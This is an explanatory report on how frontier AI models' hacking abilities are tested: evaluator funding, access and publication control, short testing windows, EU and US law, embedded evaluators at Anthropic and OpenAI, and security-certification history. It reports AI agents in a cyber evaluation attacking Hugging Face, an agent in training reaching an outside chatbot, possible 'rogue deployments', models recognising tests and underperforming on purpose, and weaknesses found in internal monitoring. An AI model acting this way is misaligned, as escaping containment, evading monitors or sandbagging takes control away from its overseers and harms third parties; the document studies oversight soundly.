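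Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, it never ran its own code using any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. Defenders may therefore have longer to prepare for some kinds of attack than for others, which a single figure for the lag can hide. The assessment was preliminary, and the institutes ran only a few of their tests because of how they had to host the model.

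Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks, so the institutes didn't need to switch them off to measure what it could do. They did disable the American models' system-level protections for the comparison, so those models' scores overstate what an ordinary user could get from them, whereas Kimi K3's scores are close to what anyone could get from it.

Moonshot later released the model's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence won't deter a criminal, and although developers can train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo that training. Monitoring, classifiers and account bans require control over access, so nobody can impose them on every copy of a released model.

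A safety case for a restricted model should therefore include an end date, which the developer should move earlier if an open-weight model matches the restricted model sooner than expected. After that date, restricting GPT-6 Astra would no longer keep its level of ability from attackers, even if it still refused 91.5% of jailbreaks. Restrictions on newer closed models would still limit access to abilities beyond that level.

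## Do evaluators have the time, access and authority they need?

The published evidence about GPT-6 Astra's safety comes almost entirely from tests that OpenAI ran, paid for or allowed. Anyone can test an open-weight model once its weights are public, but outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release. How far we can rely on the results therefore depends partly on who pays the testers, who grants access, and who can block publication of the findings.

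### Who tests, and on whose terms

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The developer | The developer | The developer, within disclosure laws |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | Developers, voluntarily | AISI publishes its own reports |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | Developers, voluntarily | CAISI publishes through NIST |
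| Irregular | Its customers, who include developers | The customer | OpenAI reviews and approves reports on its models |
| METR | Donors, though developers supply free tokens | Developers | Depends on the agreement with each developer |

CAISI is the successor to the US AISI, which tested o1. Its budget is $10 million, compared with about £66 million a year for the British AISI, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September. In October the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

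Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models for testing and relies on their goodwill. That became a problem in September, when AISI said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says outright that the Trump administration blocked access for testing bodies outside the US, but British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

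On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A month later AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. More British funding wouldn't stop another government from interrupting this access again.

METR depends less on developers for money. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. Its donors include AISI, so the two organisations aren't wholly independent of each other. METR also uses many free tokens from developers. It could probably pay for some of these itself, but only developers can give it access to their unreleased models.

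OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. That condition removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor who wants another contract may still have a reason to be lenient.

The same post includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, which require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publication and define confidential information to include the outputs of any unreleased model. Under such terms, an assessor who found something alarming in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, couldn't publish it without OpenAI's permission. The public would be most likely to miss findings about models that were never released, including any that had been dangerous inside the company.

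When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it didn't change its conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI's restraint is mildly reassuring, but we can't tell from one report how it would treat a much more damaging conclusion.

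### Days instead of weeks

In July, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face, testers described their working conditions in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Only some of the article's claims come from named people.

| Constraint | Source |
|---|---|
| Some testers get days instead of weeks before a release | Testers whom Axios doesn't name |
| Testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on use | Axios names no source |
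| Long, difficult tests are becoming too expensive to run | Axios names no source |
| One zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000 | Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp |
| Evaluators have to stay on developers' "good side" | Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher |

The claims from unnamed sources are plausible, but Axios doesn't say how many testers had short testing windows and limited access, or which developers they worked with. Chan thinks both problems result from developers' control over who may test. A tester who complains too loudly might not get access to the next model.

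In 2024, AISI described three tiers of testing and how long each took. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Adding manual elicitation and some expert attacks took one to two weeks, and the most thorough assessments took several weeks. AISI warned that the quickest tier had low accuracy and gave little confidence that it had found a model's best performance. A tester with only a few days would therefore get the weakest evidence. The hardest cyber tests have also become much longer since then.

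GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. If the developer's usage cap allowed only one run at a time, an evaluator with five days could finish two. If both failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate would be about 78%, so the evaluator would still know very little about whether the model could do the task. Eleven runs would take nearly 20 days, and more money wouldn't shorten that unless the developer also lifted the cap.

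Canal's figure concerns another bottleneck, the cost of obtaining unpublished flaws. A customer had asked EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would find and exploit serious flaws of this kind. Canal said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about zero-days, competing with bidders such as the Russian and North Korean governments. At his prices, a benchmark as large as ExploitBench, with 41 flaws, would cost about $2 million to $4 million, or 20% to 40% of CAISI's annual budget. It would also lose its value quickly, because the flaws would stop being zero-days once the evaluator reported them to the software's makers. Keeping them secret would leave the public exposed.

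Instead of buying flaws, evaluators can give models real products with no known flaw, as Irregular does and as OpenAI's experts did with GPT-6 Astra. One developer told Canal that its model could search the open internet for vulnerabilities itself, but after the July incidents that looks like a very poor way to avoid the cost of buying them.

### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring adversarial evaluation of AI cyber capabilities. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models using state-of-the-art methods, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2025. In August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to enforce them, including the power to demand access to a model and evaluate it, a power AISI lacks.

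The Act doesn't say how many runs or tokens are enough. Its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail and names "cyber offence" as a risk that signatories must assess. They must try to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve, and guard against models that underperform on purpose. They must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code would rule out many of the weak tests that evaluators have criticised if developers followed it closely. But someone at the Commission would have to judge whether a test using, say, 50 million tokens matched what a realistic attacker could achieve.

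California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The summary must include what part outside evaluators played, but developers don't have to use any. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This definition suits cases where a model takes unauthorised action much better than ordinary misuse, where a person directs the model.

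New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, but only from 2028. Another California proposal, SB 813, would have state-approved private bodies certify developers. As introduced in 2025, it offered certified developers some protection in court.

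The only federal arrangement is the voluntary White House accord of September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord did not specify who would fund the evaluators or what access they would get, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

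Laws move slowly compared with the models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The European code asks signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the leading models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about 2.4-fold in six months. At the same rate, it would grow almost sevenfold from December 2026 to the start of 2028, when audits could begin in Illinois. A law can avoid this problem by imposing a duty at each release, as SB 53 does with its risk summaries, instead of on a fixed schedule.

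Release is a late trigger, since the July incidents happened before any release. The laws also cover some risks that arise before release. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. OpenAI has a single process for the Californian and European rules, and it covers internal use in some cases, when the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight.

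Courts can also act after the event. California sued OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that a voluntary evaluator would not see, but it comes too late to inform the decision that led to the harm.

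### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Developers have responded to the incidents by letting some evaluators work inside their companies. Six METR employees now have offices and equipment at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the details of model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

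Most evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding external evaluators within AI companies. Testing the finished model comes too late to catch harm during internal use. It also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of the model, or how staff respond to a warning. Models can also recognise tests, which is another reason to look beyond how they behave in them.

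Shorter projects suggest that deep access turns up problems that a few days of testing a finished model could not. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research did a similar exercise at OpenAI, reported in October, with a similar result. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge.

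Six people can still examine only a small part of a large company's work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize Anthropic, because large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established practice. Banks also can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

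Financial ties are another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but a critical report could put a valuable partnership at risk.

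OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

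Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The passages Mowshowitz quotes support this, since OpenAI provides only "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

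Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Evaluators who rely on frank conversations also have reason to worry that staff will be wary of talking, whichever side is right about three dismissals at OpenAI in October. Two of the dismissed employees, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and it disputed Balesni's description of a climate of fear.

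Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because every outsider who can see an unreleased model or its training data is another target for spies and thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to several leading laboratories would be an especially attractive target.

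The new agreements mostly concern conduct and monitoring. They do little to support the capability tests that need long runs on hard cyber ranges. Some of the work planned by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is an exception, as its plans include adversarial testing.

### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks outside testing should happen while a model is still in training. He argued after the Hugging Face attack that "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already." OpenAI's September incident, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, supports his argument.

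Evaluators could test a checkpoint whenever training passed a set point. In 2024, AISI suggested testing a model when it first overtook the previous best on general benchmarks, and again after major updates or the release of new tools. Testing during training would give evaluators more time, because they could build a suitable cyber range while training continued. It would also let the developer add protections before the model became more capable.

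An early result can go out of date before the model is finished, however, because further training may add abilities or change its behavior. Evaluators would have to repeat at least some tests on the final version. Earlier testing also needs containment that works from the start. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so running such a test earlier would not have made it safer. Chan thinks earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring would all help, but that none of them solves the problem of confining a system much smarter than the people who built its sandbox.

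### Shared standards, and what happened with security certification

If evaluators agreed on methods, each new test would take less negotiation, and outsiders could compare results across developers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports open technical practices that governments, companies and assessors could use in different countries. AISI reports that an international network of government institutes met in Seoul in July to work on best practice. Developers partly agree on what to test for. The Frontier Model Forum found that most developers' thresholds concern either help for people with little expertise or attacks that a model carries out alone. They rarely address how much a model would help highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most damage.

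A standard can also keep an outdated method in use. The US AISI's test of o1 in 2024 ended each attempt after 100 messages, which was reasonable for the models of the time. If that limit had become a rule, a developer could have followed it in 2026 and missed most of what its model could do. Reporting standards would stay useful for longer, because requiring evaluators to state the token budget makes sense whatever the budget is.

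Computer security took 16 years to get from the first American evaluation criteria to a shared international method. The US Department of Defense published its criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. European countries developed their own, and the two traditions merged in the Common Criteria, which first appeared in 1996 and became an international standard in 1999. The products it covered, such as operating systems and smart cards, changed much more slowly than today's AI models.

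Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer usually pays a private laboratory to test its product. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with its assessors, but under the Common Criteria a national body also approves the laboratory, oversees its work and issues the certificate. A company can pay for its own evaluation without ruining it if another body decides who is qualified and whether the work is good enough, but no such body exists for tests of AI models' hacking ability.

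A certificate applies to one version of a product in a stated configuration. If the manufacturer makes a small change, it can submit an analysis of the effects, and the certifying body may extend the certificate without a full new test. A major change requires re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier evidence that still applies. Even a security patch creates a new version, so a customer may have to choose between the certified version and the safer, patched one.

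This system works because engineers can usually list what changed in a program and which functions the change affects, but further training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that nobody can fully trace. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra resisted some jailbreaks less well than its predecessor, and developers might not have predicted that from the changes they intended. Until developers can show which abilities and safeguards an update doesn't affect, every substantial update is closer to a major change.

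Common Criteria evaluators also rate how hard a product is to attack, based on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment an attacker would need. AI makes these ratings less stable. A flaw that would have taken an expert a month to exploit when the product was certified might later take a novice with an AI agent a day, even though the product hasn't changed.

### Slowing development until the tests catch up

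If evaluation can't speed up enough, development could slow down instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a slower pace and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. By contrast, NDTV describes companies pitching evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without delay.

A lasting slowdown in AI development would make tests much easier to build. With horizons doubling every 4.7 months, a range that takes five months to build and should last another year needs tasks about 12 times as long as the current horizon. If the doubling time were twice as long, the tasks would need to be only 3.5 times as long as the current horizon. A single pause would help evaluators finish the tests already under way, but later tests would become outdated as quickly as before once development resumed its old pace.

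People oppose a slowdown for several reasons. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and doesn't want to hold back an industry that is driving the American economy and stock market. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned the British government against heavy-handed regulation that would stifle competitiveness.

The strongest argument against a slowdown in cybersecurity is that defenders need better models too. In internal exercises, the British government used leading models to find more than 400 software flaws in public systems, then patched them. Delaying the next model would delay the discovery of flaws that current ones miss. A slowdown by American companies alone would also give open-weight developers, whose models are much harder to control, time to catch up.

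These arguments are stronger against delaying release to trusted defenders than against slowing training. A developer could give a finished model to selected software companies while outsiders completed their tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But this wouldn't prevent harm during training, and it would leave smaller organisations waiting. The argument about competitors depends on whether foreign developers would also slow down, which evaluators can't learn by testing a model.

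More time would help with only some of the constraints. Evaluators could use it to build cyber ranges, repeat long runs and carry out trials with human attackers. It wouldn't give them the right to test a model if its developer refused, or to publish a finding that a contract allowed the developer to block.
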